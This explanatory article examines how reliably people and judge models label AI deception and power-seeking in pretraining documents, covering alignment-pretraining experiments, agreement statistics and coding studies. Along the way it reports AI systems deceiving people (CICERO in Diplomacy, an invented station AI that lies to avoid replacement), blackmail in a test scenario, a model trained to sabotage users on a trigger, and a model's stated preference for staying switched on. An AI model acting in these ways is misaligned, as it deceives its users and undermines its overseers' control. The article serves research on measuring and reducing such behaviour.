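# How reliable are human and language-model labels for AI deception and power-seeking in training documents?

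## What is being labelled, and why does reliability matter?

A label for AI deception or power-seeking records a judgement about whether a single document shows an AI deceiving people or gaining power that nobody gave it. Researchers label the documents used to train language models to find out how often AI misbehaves in them and whether those portrayals affect the models trained on them. Either people or language models can do the labelling, though language models are much faster. Both mislabel some documents, and those errors affect every count or experiment that uses the labels.

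The labelled text is a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of documents, mostly web pages, on which a language model first trains. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly after each prediction. These corpora are far too big for anyone to read. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 500 billion tokens, or about 500 million documents. Such corpora contain novels, forum arguments, news reports and papers on AI safety, as well as recipes and product pages. Developers teach the model to answer as a helpful assistant later, in post-training. Many add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

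### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. According to the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, a model that trains on text about misaligned AIs becomes more likely to behave that way. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, set out the idea in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025).

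A model would learn a general pattern of how AIs act from many documents, much as it learns that Paris is in France. When a later prompt identified it as an AI assistant, it would produce text that fit the pattern. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment with a harmless trait. Researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When a prompt then identified the model as Latent's AI, it replied in German. Turner told Transformer that the worry about misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

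Others doubt that it matters much in practice. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining text does. Its example is Claude, Anthropic's model, which mostly behaves like the assistant it learned to be in post-training and hardly at all like the Terminator. On this view, one more story about a bad AI makes very little difference. The group had reason to address the point, because critics had said its own AI takeover scenario might help to cause one. The disagreement is largely about the size of the effect, which experiments can measure.

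Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The researchers trained one model on ordinary, unfiltered text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, that made up about 1% of the total. One of these two received documents showing AIs taking misaligned actions in high-stakes situations, and the other received documents showing AIs taking aligned ones.

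The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Of these, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts on AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether any effect of the documents extends to other situations.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
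|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model is not far from chance. The extra misalignment documents changed its result by only six points, and did not change it on the textbook questions. The good examples changed the model's answers far more than the bad ones did. The filtered model's results support the hypothesis somewhat better, since removing AI discussion lowered the share of misaligned answers on both sets of questions.

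Post-training narrowed some of these gaps. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on added alignment documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Oddly, the model trained on extra misalignment documents now did better than the unfiltered model. Each condition had a single training run, so nobody knows how much the results would vary by chance. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining*, which used far fewer synthetic documents and a different training schedule, reported rates of 41% for the unfiltered model, 61% for the model with added misalignment documents and 4% for the model with added alignment documents. The effects went in the same direction in both versions, but the increase from misalignment documents shrank from twenty points to six.

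OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a test on a stronger model. Tomek Korbak and colleagues midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, about 340 million tokens. One run used the aligned documents, another used the misaligned ones, and a third skipped midtraining. All three models then went through reasoning training, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. On most chat tests, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks and has chances to cheat or break rules covertly, the averages did not differ significantly.

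OpenAI suggests that the extra documents may have made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If that is right, a label for a document's topic would predict its effect about as well as a label for the behaviour it shows.

Results from Anthropic point the other way. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude most likely learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Gains from this kind of training survived later reinforcement learning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the effect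 much less durable. In their invented shipping task, a model trained on 190 million tokens about a trading charter followed the charter 90% of the time when the later fine-tuning examples fitted both the charter and plain profit-seeking. When 2% of those examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed it only 13% of the time.

So text about AI can shift a model's answers to questions that resemble the text. Whether it also shifts behaviour in less similar situations seems to depend on how the model is trained, and the kind of document used is one of the differences between these experiments. OpenAI's suggestions for future work include trying other mixtures of documents. Doing that with real web text requires sorting the documents by what they show.

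### Where the labels came in

Tice and colleagues needed only coarse labels. Their synthetic documents were labelled from the start, because the researchers had told the generating models which action the AI should take. They labelled natural text only to build their filter. Most of the 529 documents they labelled were web pages with science-fiction terms, articles from the forum LessWrong, or items from a collection of AI safety literature. Some had nothing to do with AI, some discussed it neutrally, and a few showed it behaving well. The other 230 went into one broad class, which covered all discussion of misaligned AI and any text that showed intelligent non-human entities in conflict with humans.

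The researchers then wrote a keyword list meant to catch all 230 while flagging less than a tenth of the training data. Some terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "RLHF" (a common post-training method), were enough to flag a document on their own. Otherwise, the filter flagged a document if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous", anywhere in the text. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The flagged documents included a news report about a public meeting on military AI ethics and a podcast transcript that combined an advertisement for a networking course with a remark about genocidal conflict between humans and an equally intelligent species.

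In their appendix on the filtering, Tice and colleagues do not report how many people read each of the 529 labelled documents or how often the labellers agreed. The omission does little harm for a filter this broad. Two readers might disagree over whether a story shows deception or an honest malfunction, but the filter removes the story either way. Wrongly removing a document also does little harm, since the researchers replaced what they removed with other text from the corpus. They say they put catching everything ahead of avoiding false alarms. A more serious weakness is that they used the same 230 documents to develop the filter and to test it, so a perfect score on them does not guarantee a perfect score on the rest of the corpus.

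Because the filter was so broad, the results don't show which of the removed documents mattered. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among its most common triggers, so the fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 31% could have come from removing stories about AI villains, safety papers, or articles about ordinary software. A keyword list also cannot separate the two kinds of synthetic document. The alignment documents often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then decides against it, so they share most of their vocabulary with the misalignment documents. The filter would probably flag both, even though the alignment documents lowered the misaligned share to 9% and the misalignment documents raised it to 51%.

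A study of which depictions matter has to draw that line, and the evidence suggests that it needs others too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated internal features that can push a model towards misaligned answers. Texts about villains and domination ranked near the top. But when the researchers fine-tuned models on cleaned-up versions of such human-written texts, at most 4.58% of answers were misaligned, and the model with that score gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material produced up to 10.42% misaligned answers, with far less incoherence. In these experiments, a dark subject was clearly not enough by itself to cause much misalignment, though fine-tuning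 a finished model is quite different from pretraining.

The character doesn't have to be an AI, either. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that assistants took on traits of human characters who resembled them. One model was trained on 6,000 stories about a helper and a help-seeker, only 100 of which contained sabotage. It then sabotaged its user 16% of the time when the user supplied the trigger. Bronson Schoen had raised a related doubt in a comment on TurnTrout's post. An analysis had traced a model's stated preference for staying switched on back to its training text. The most influential passage was a script about HAL 9000, but the second most influential was about an exhausted man facing a snake. Labels that cover only AI characters would miss both the passage about the man and the stories about the sabotaging helper.

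Some proposals use labels to decide how a model trains. Transformer describes conditional pretraining, in which developers mark stories about AI as "good" or "bad" and train the model not to draw on the bad ones. Minder and colleagues did something comparable for harmful content in general. A classifier scored every document in their corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and they treated documents scoring 3 or more as harmful. These contained 5.5% of the tokens. They kept one model from learning from those documents. For others, they inserted short moral reflections into the documents and into an equal amount of harmless text. With a cut-off like that, a classifier that scores documents one point too low changes what the model learns from millions of documents. Errors also distort counts. If few documents show a deceptive AI, false alarms can outnumber the real cases even when the false-alarm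 rate is low.

### Coders, codebooks and judge models

A coder is a person who labels documents using a codebook, which is a set of written rules with definitions and examples. A judge model is a language model that researchers prompt or train to assign the same labels. Researchers test both against reference labels, which they treat as correct, usually because several coders agreed on them. Researchers have no independent way to check these reference labels, so if coders disagree with each other, a judge model's score against their verdict is hard to interpret.

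Few studies have measured agreement on deception and power-seeking labels for training documents. Most of the evidence comes from labels on model outputs, games, literature and social media. It applies only partly to training documents, because a web page or a novel can be longer, more ironic or less clear about motives than a chatbot's answer.

An invented 6,000-word story shows how a long document can be hard to label. A station computer called Warden tells the crew that an airlock is faulty and takes over the door controls. The reader learns only on the last page that the airlock worked and that Warden feared replacement. The narrator, an engineer, forgives Warden.

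A keyword filter would flag the story if it contained the words "AI" and "dangerous", even if "dangerous" described only the airlock, but a coder has to decide what happened. A coder who stopped before the last page would have seen only a fault report and a sensible precaution, and could reasonably record an AI doing its job. The last page makes the report look like strategic deception (roughly, deliberately causing a false belief to reach a goal), provided that Warden knew the airlock worked. The narrator's forgiveness does not change what Warden did, though it may tempt a coder to choose a milder label.

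Warden's control of the doors is harder to label. It might count as covert power-seeking, which means taking control beyond one's task while hiding it. But Warden took the controls in full view of the crew and hid only the reason, and door safety may well have been part of its job. Two careful coders could disagree about this label unless the codebook states whether a hidden motive is enough.

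## How is agreement between coders measured?

Two careful coders can disagree about a story like Warden's. To measure how often this happens across a whole sample, researchers usually have the coders label the same documents separately and then compare their labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of documents on which the labels match. When a label is rare, raw agreement can be very high even if the coders seldom apply it to the same documents. Statisticians have proposed several alternatives, which can give very different values for the same labels.

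Suppose two coders read 1,000 documents and mark those that show an AI deceiving someone. Both mark the same 10. Each also marks 10 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 970.

### Five statistics for the same labels

**Raw agreement** is the share of documents that both coders labeled the same way. Both coders marked 10 of the 1,000 documents and neither marked 970, so raw agreement is (10 + 970) / 1,000 = 98%. Almost all of it comes from the documents that neither coder marked.

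**Positive agreement** leaves those documents out. It is twice the number of documents that both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks they made, which here is (2 × 10) / (20 + 20) = 0.50. So when one coder marked a document, the other also marked it only half the time. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) points out that this is the same quantity as the F1 score, which is common in machine learning. Negative agreement, the matching figure for rejections, is 0.99.

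**Cohen's kappa** compares raw agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce. Jacob Cohen introduced it in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960). The formula is:

kappa = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the coders would agree if each marked documents at their own rate but ignored the content. Both coders mark 2% of documents. By chance they would both mark 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of them and both reject 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04%, so expected agreement is 96.08%. Observed agreement is 98%, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

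**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

To calculate alpha, Krippendorff (2011) pools all the coders' labels in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*. Here the pool has 40 marks among 2,000 labels. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the pool differ, which is 3.92%. The coders actually disagreed on 2% of documents, so alpha is also 0.49 (1 − 2/3.92). Alpha and kappa are usually close when there are two coders and a large sample.

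**Gwet's AC1** uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of documents the coders mark. Gwet designed it for cases like this one (*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, 2008). Here expected agreement is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 3.92%, so AC1 is (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98.

The table compares this case with two others that have the same raw agreement. In the evenly split case, both coders mark the same 490 documents, each marks 10 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 490. In the last case, one coder marks 20 documents and the other marks none.

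| Statistic | Rare label | Evenly split label | One coder marks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Positive agreement | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The coders disagree on 20 documents in every column. That is about 4% of the disagreements chance would produce with an evenly split label (about 500), but about half of those it would produce with the rare label (about 39).

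Covert power-seeking is likely to be even rarer than deception, because a document has to show an AI both gaining control and hiding it. Adding irrelevant documents inflates raw agreement. If the coders rejected another 99,000 recipes and product pages, raw agreement would rise to 99.98%, while kappa would stay at about 0.50. With this many rejections, kappa nearly equals positive agreement. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* uses this fact for medical scans, where nobody can count the places where a reader correctly saw nothing.

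### The dispute over correcting for chance

Critics think kappa is too low when a label is rare. In Gwet's example, two raters sort 125 people into a positive and a negative category. They agree on 118 (94.4%), yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet thinks raters like these should count as highly reliable, and AC1 for the same data is 0.94. Xie (2013) also argues for AC1 over kappa.

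Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of documents that truly carry the label. Suppose two coders each correctly label 95% of the documents that carry the label and 95% of those that don't, and their mistakes are independent. Their raw agreement is 90.5% at any prevalence. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 when half the documents carry the label and 0.25 when 2% do. Two studies with equally accurate coders could therefore report very different kappas just because the label is more common in one sample.

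Gwet blames kappa's definition of chance agreement. In his account, coders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and a guess is a fair coin toss. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so he estimates it from how evenly the labels are split, as 4p(1 − p). That gives 100% for an even split and about 8% in the example with the rare label. Half of those guesses would match by luck, giving the 3.92% chance agreement.

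This estimate seems to be the weak point of AC1 for labels like deception. A coder who is unsure about a document may leave it unmarked, and a bored coder may leave everything unmarked. Neither is choosing labels by coin toss, but the formula would count both as hardly guessing at all. That is why AC1 is still 0.98 in the last column of the table, where one coder found none of the documents that the other marked. In Gwet's own example, one rater put two people in the rare category and the other put in five, with nobody in common, so a researcher who cared mainly about that category, like one looking for deceptive AIs, would be right to say that the raters did not agree on it at all.

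The argument from prevalence has a weakness too. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, objected that such criticisms of kappa relied on a very specific model of how people reach a diagnosis. Gwet's calculation assumes that coders are equally accurate on documents with and without the label. That is doubtful for web text, since hardly anyone would mistake a recipe for AI deception. Even if the assumption held, a low kappa would be a useful warning, because at a prevalence of 2%, coders who wrongly marked 5% of the documents without the label would be wrong about roughly seven in ten of the documents they marked.

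Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish agreement, which is how close two sets of labels are, from reliability, which is how well the labels distinguish cases within a particular population. The same coders can be reliable on a sample full of robot stories and unreliable on the open web. Kappa is better suited to measuring reliability, so its dependence on prevalence is a problem only if someone compares kappas from different corpora as though they measured the coders' skill.

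A second problem with kappa, which is harder to defend, is that it can rise when coders apply a label at different rates, even if they agree no more often. If two coders agree on 60 of 100 documents and apply the label to 60 and 70 of them, kappa is 0.13. If they apply it to 60 and 30, kappa is 0.26, because the larger difference in their rates lowers the agreement expected by chance. A judge model that labels half as many documents as the human coder could therefore score better than one that labels about the same number. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) traces this problem and the one with rare labels to 1990 work by Feinstein and Cicchetti, who proposed reporting positive and negative agreement separately.

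That advice is sensible for deception and power-seeking labels. Positive agreement isn't corrected for chance, so it would overstate agreement on a very common label, because coders who marked 90% of documents at random would score 0.90. For a label on 2% of documents, random marking would score only 0.02. The most useful figures to publish alongside kappa or alpha are the four counts behind them, from which readers can calculate any of these statistics. Without those counts, readers can learn very little from a high AC1 for a rare label.

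### Several coders, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's original kappa requires two coders who both label every document. With more coders, researchers usually average the agreement over every pair. They could instead count only unanimous or majority agreement, which would produce a different figure from the same labels. Fleiss extended Scott's pi to several coders in 1971, and the result is often called Fleiss's kappa. AC1 also works for several coders.

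Large projects rarely have every coder read every document. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) recommends Krippendorff's alpha as the standard measure partly because it can be calculated when some labels are missing. Alpha compares every pair of labels given to the same document and ignores documents with only one label.

Alpha can also account for how far apart two labels are. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four coders give 12 items a value from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as category names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The labels are the same each time, but alpha is higher when distance counts because, on two of the three items where the coders disagreed, a single coder was one step away from the rest.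 An alpha for an ordered scale is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used. Cohen's *Weighted kappa* (1968) made a similar change to kappa, giving partial credit when two labels are close. Gwet's counterpart for AC1 is AC2, which his software package, *Computing Chance-Corrected Agreement Coefficients (CAC)* (2019), can calculate.

Giving partial credit for close scores can hide disagreements that matter. On the harm scale that Minder and colleagues used, scores of 2 and 3 are only one point apart, but the difference decides whether a document counts as harmful. A team that uses such a cut-off should also measure agreement on which side of it each document falls.

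### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 as "substantial". The word comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, where Landis and Koch (1977) also called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and anything above 0.80 "almost perfect". They wanted consistent wording for their main example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis from the same patient records. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that a kappa of 0.61 was good enough for any particular purpose.

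The thresholds for alpha are stricter. Krippendorff wrote in 2004 that it is customary to require at least 0.800, and that 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit for tentative conclusions (quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*). Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to his 1980 textbook, where he remarked that correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability was below that level. Computational linguists later adopted the figure for kappa, although they mostly used their labels to train classifiers.

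Reidsma and Carletta tested whether the threshold made sense for that use. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors like those human coders make, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. Random errors largely didn't affect what the network learned, even at a low kappa. When the simulated coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its score on the remaining items was then inflated, because the test labels contained the same errors. Where the real pattern was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

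The simulation used artificial data with five labels of roughly equal frequency, so its exact figures don't carry over to rare labels in training documents. Even so, a consistent bias among coders probably does more harm there than scattered lapses of attention at the same kappa. If coders tended to excuse an AI whenever the narrator forgave it, as Warden's narrator does, a judge model trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

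Rare labels also make these thresholds much harder to reach. If two coders each marked 20 documents out of 1,000 and had 16 in common, their raw agreement would be 99.2%, but their kappa would be just under 0.80.

### What a sample of 50 can show

Agreement statistics are estimates, and small samples make them imprecise. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbot answers were deceptive. To check its judgments, they drew 50 random scenarios from a dataset that pairs a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and picked one of the two answers for each scenario with equal probability. One person labelled these answers without seeing the dataset's labels. GPT-4o agreed with that person on 43 of the 50 answers (86%), which gave a kappa of 0.72. The researchers called this substantial, citing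 Landis and Koch.

Hollinsworth and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for raw agreement of 76% to 94%. With labels this evenly split, agreement expected by chance is about 50%, so the interval corresponds to kappas from roughly 0.52 to 0.88. That range runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect", and from well below Krippendorff's lower limit to above his usual requirement. An earlier study of the same method reported 91% agreement, which Hollinsworth and colleagues note is within their interval. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish a judge model that disagrees with a person 14% of the time from one that disagrees 9% of the time.

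Having a single human annotator further limits the result, because we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with the first. GPT-4o could also answer "ambiguous", an option the person did not have.

The check was reasonable for its purpose, which was to judge chatbot answers against facts supplied in the prompt, but a team should not expect a kappa of 0.72 on training documents. Suppose the judge model still disagreed with the person 14% of the time on both deceptive and truthful material, but the person marked only 2% of documents as deceptive. Raw agreement would remain 86%, but kappa would fall to 0.17. A random sample of 50 such documents would contain one deceptive document on average, so it would provide almost no information about how well the judge model finds them. A team would need either a much larger sample or one with extra deceptive documents added. If documents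 were added, kappa would describe that sample and not the corpus.

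## How well do human coders agree on deception and power-seeking, and where do they split?

Coders agree fairly well about deception when they can see what the AI knew and wanted, but much less when they have to infer it. Published results range from about 50% agreement on what artificial characters do in short stories to a kappa of 0.87 on short scenarios that put a model under pressure to lie. Very few researchers have measured agreement on power-seeking. None of these studies used a sample from a pretraining corpus.

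### The judgements inside each label

Coders make three judgements for each label, and a document gets the label only if all three answers are yes. For strategic deception, they decide whether an agent did something misleading, whether it knew the truth, and whether it was trying to create a false belief. For covert power-seeking, they decide whether the agent gained control or resources, whether the gain went beyond what its task required, and whether the agent hid what it was doing.

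In the Warden story, the false fault report is clearly misleading, but coders have to infer whether Warden knew it was false, because the story doesn't include its sensor readings. A coder who imagines a bad reading would call the report an honest mistake. Coders also have to infer Warden's aim from its fear of being replaced. That fear gives it a motive to lie, but it might also make Warden overcautious about airlocks.

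For covert power-seeking, the gain in control is clear, and adding one sentence to the codebook could settle whether a hidden motive counts as concealment. Coders would still be unable to tell whether the takeover went beyond Warden's task, because the story never describes the task.

Researchers also disagree about what a coder must judge before labelling something deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. They do not require the agent to know that the beliefs are false, because it is hard to say whether AI systems have beliefs at all. One of their examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the strategy game Diplomacy. After a ten-minute outage, CICERO told a human player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A coder would have little evidence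 for deciding whether CICERO knew this was false. The evidence is much stronger in another game, where CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea and then promised to defend England.

Dropping the requirement should raise agreement, but it also widens the label. Park and colleagues, for example, count both a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and its repetition of popular misconceptions as deception. When coders do have to judge what a machine believed, fiction can be easier to code than news about a system like CICERO, because a novelist can simply state the belief.

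Coders who make three judgements also have three chances to disagree. Suppose two coders agree on each judgement in 90% of documents. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of documents. But the disagreements probably overlap, because a coder who sees Warden as a confused machine will doubt both its knowledge and its aim. Agreement on all three would be 90% if the disagreements always fell on the same documents, and 70% if they never did.

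The final yes-or-no labels can match more often than that, because two coders can record "no deception" for different reasons. One may decide that Warden did not know the airlock worked. The other may decide that it knew, but sent a routine alert without meaning to convince anyone.

How often this happens depends on the sample. Suppose both coders answer yes to a given judgement in a share *a* of documents, and each coder alone answers yes in another 5%. With three independent judgements, both coders give the final label to *a*³ of the documents, and each coder gives it to (*a* + 0.05)³, so their final labels differ in 2[(*a* + 0.05)³ − *a*³] of documents. If *a* is 0.45, the final labels agree in 93% of documents and kappa is 0.69. If *a* is 0.85, as it might be in a sample chosen for AIs that behave suspiciously, they agree in 77% and kappa is 0.42. In both samples, the coders disagree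 on each judgement in 10% of documents. Their final labels agree more often in the first sample mainly because the coders have more chances to say no for different reasons.

### Stories about artificial beings

*Evaluating LLM Performance in Character Analysis* (Jang and Jung, 2024) is the closest study to coding AI characters in training documents. It used the 11 stories with artificial beings as main characters, including a care robot, an AI judge and a spaceship's computer, from the 30 winners of the Korean Science Fiction Award between 2016 and 2022. Five coders experienced in Korean literature read every story in full. They marked each passage that described something an artificial being did or thought, and gave it one of eight labels: communication, sensory act, motion, body change, emotion, cognition, judgement or miscellaneous. None of these labels concerns deception or power, so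 the results are only indirect evidence of how well coders agree on either.

The coders agreed about half the time. Jang and Jung first compared the labels that two coders had used in each sentence, ignoring which words they had marked, and found average agreement of 42.6%. They then compared the marked passages, giving full credit for a perfect match and half credit for a partial one, and found 53.3%. Neither figure corrects for chance agreement, so neither is comparable with a kappa.

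Agreement between pairs of coders on the sentence measure ranged from 7.5% to 67.2%. The pairs that agreed most consisted of the paper's first author and one of two coders with doctorates in literature. Similar training seems to increase agreement, though it may do so by giving coders the same assumptions without making them more accurate.

Much of the disagreement was about which passages to mark. In a story about an AI stored on a server, four coders each marked between 40 and 62 passages, and the fifth marked 204. Coders who give one label to a whole document don't have to mark passages, but they still have to notice the passage that determines the label.

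The two language models in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, also differed from people mainly in their choice of passages. Between 65% and 69% of the passages Claude marked overlapped with one a person had marked, compared with 42% to 47% for GPT-4o. Where passages overlapped, the labels matched in more than 65% of cases and often in more than 80%. This was a lenient test, because a model had to match only one of the five coders. Both models date from 2024. They read the stories in pieces of about 5,000 characters, which may have made it harder to keep track of who was who.

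### Constructed scenarios and games

Agreement is much higher on short scenarios that researchers wrote to tempt a model into deceiving someone. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts on model deception labeled DeepSeek-R1's output in 600 scenarios. Each output contained a response and a "thought", the reasoning that the prompt asked the model to write out. The experts looked for three types of deception: falsification, concealment of important facts, and equivocation (using vague language to mask a problem). They agreed on 93.8% of the thoughts (kappa 0.870) and 91.8% of the responses (kappa 0.836). Nearly half the responses were deceptive, so the problem with rare labels does not affect these kappas.

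The prompts gave the experts much of the information they would otherwise have had to infer. In one scenario, the model plays a conference speaker who has won no national awards but wants to list one to impress the audience. The prompt states what the speaker knows and wants, so the coder mostly has to decide whether the response misleads. The 91.8% therefore mostly reflects agreement on whether responses mislead, rather than on knowledge and intent as well.

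The experts agreed least on responses in the education scenarios, with 78.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.554. In the other four subject areas, which included healthcare and the economy, kappa was at least 0.868. The agreement percentages work out to 26 disagreements among the 120 education responses and 23 among the other 480. About 43% of the education responses were deceptive, so the low kappa cannot be due to the deceptive label being rare.

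Cai and colleagues attribute the low figure to the difficulty of telling strategic equivocation from simplification for learners. A teacher who tells children that electrons circle the nucleus like planets knows this is inaccurate, and only the teacher's aim separates it from deception. The experts agreed on more of the thoughts in these scenarios (88.3%), perhaps because written reasoning makes a model's aim easier to see. Web text contains many simplified explanations, so a codebook for training documents would need a rule for them.

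Two researchers in *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) also agreed closely, on 92% of one set of 50 model responses to software tasks and 90% of a second set of 50.

Agreement was lower on a more complex game. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language models talked to each other and then each chose one of four rooms. Three rooms held food, which was worth most to a model that was alone in the room, and any model that chose the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. Only one model was told which room was the death room, and it was not instructed to deceive the others. Three human coders classified this informed model's behaviour in 24 of the 392 games, using eight categories that ranged from disclosing the death room to luring another player into it. Alpha was 0.71, or 0.76 when the categories were merged into honest, mixed and deceptive. Both figures are imprecise because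 they come from only 24 games.

Casey and colleagues trace most of the remaining disagreement to two codebook rules. The first treats proposing a plan that puts another player in the death room differently from going along with one, so the label depends on who proposed the plan first. The second covers a model that deceives someone and later gives a warning. The deception still counts, and the game is labeled "mixed". Labels differed on these points even though the codebook addressed both. Both situations could easily come up in training documents, where an AI character might go along with a lie that a human started, or lie in chapter one and confess in chapter ten.

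The definition of deception can affect the reported rate more than any of these disagreements. Casey and colleagues count silence as deception if the informed model neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. Their classifier, which combines labels from three judge models, found deception in 285 of the 392 games (73%). Only one game fell in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge, although games in other categories may have included such statements. Coders whose codebook required a false statement could agree perfectly and still report a very different rate.

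### News about dangerous AI

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used real web text but asked a simpler question. They drew 400 sentences from popular news sites, each of which mentioned AI and contained language related to danger. Half came from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and half from the six months after. Two coders, one with a background in computer science and the other in social science, decided whether each sentence presented AI as a source of danger, a protection against it, or neither.

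The coders agreed on 78.5% of the earlier sentences (kappa 0.675) and 81.5% of the later ones (kappa 0.637). Kappa fell while raw agreement rose because the labels were less evenly spread in the later sentences, about two thirds of which presented AI as a danger, up from about a third.

The coders also sorted the sentences into finer categories, and they differed over fiction. The computer scientist put 16 of the 200 earlier sentences in a category for fictional references and text that an AI had produced on request, while the social scientist put none there. That category counted as neutral, so a passing mention of a murderous film robot would not count as dangerous AI. A study of how documents depict AI would have to count it, so a codebook written for news could miss many of the documents that matter most to such a study.

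The same two people agreed less when they coded how human-like the language about AI was. They agreed on 65% of the earlier sentences (kappa 0.545) and 59.5% of the later ones (kappa 0.425). Ryazanov and colleagues partly attribute the disagreement to the coders' backgrounds. The computer scientist more often saw nothing human-like, or only a standard technical term such as "machine learning". The same difference could affect deception labels, because a coder who reads "the AI wanted" as a figure of speech has no reason to look for an aim.

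Coders can also reach similar totals for different reasons. The two coders put 64 and 63 of the later sentences in the most human-like category, but the computer scientist classed 21 of them as presenting AI with emotions, while the social scientist classed only 2 that way.

### Why constructed scenarios produce more agreement

The four main studies differ in almost everything that could affect agreement.

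| Study | What coders read | How they learned what the AI knew | Guidance on hard cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and Jung | 11 whole stories | Inferred it from the story | Use their own interpretation | 42.6% or 53.3%, not corrected for chance |
| Cai and colleagues | 600 short responses | The prompt stated the facts | Three defined types of deception | Kappa 0.836 |
| Casey and colleagues | Records of 24 games | The rules of the game fixed it | Detailed decision rules | Alpha 0.71 |
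| Ryazanov and colleagues | 400 single sentences | Not needed for the label | Three broad categories | Kappa 0.675 and 0.637 |

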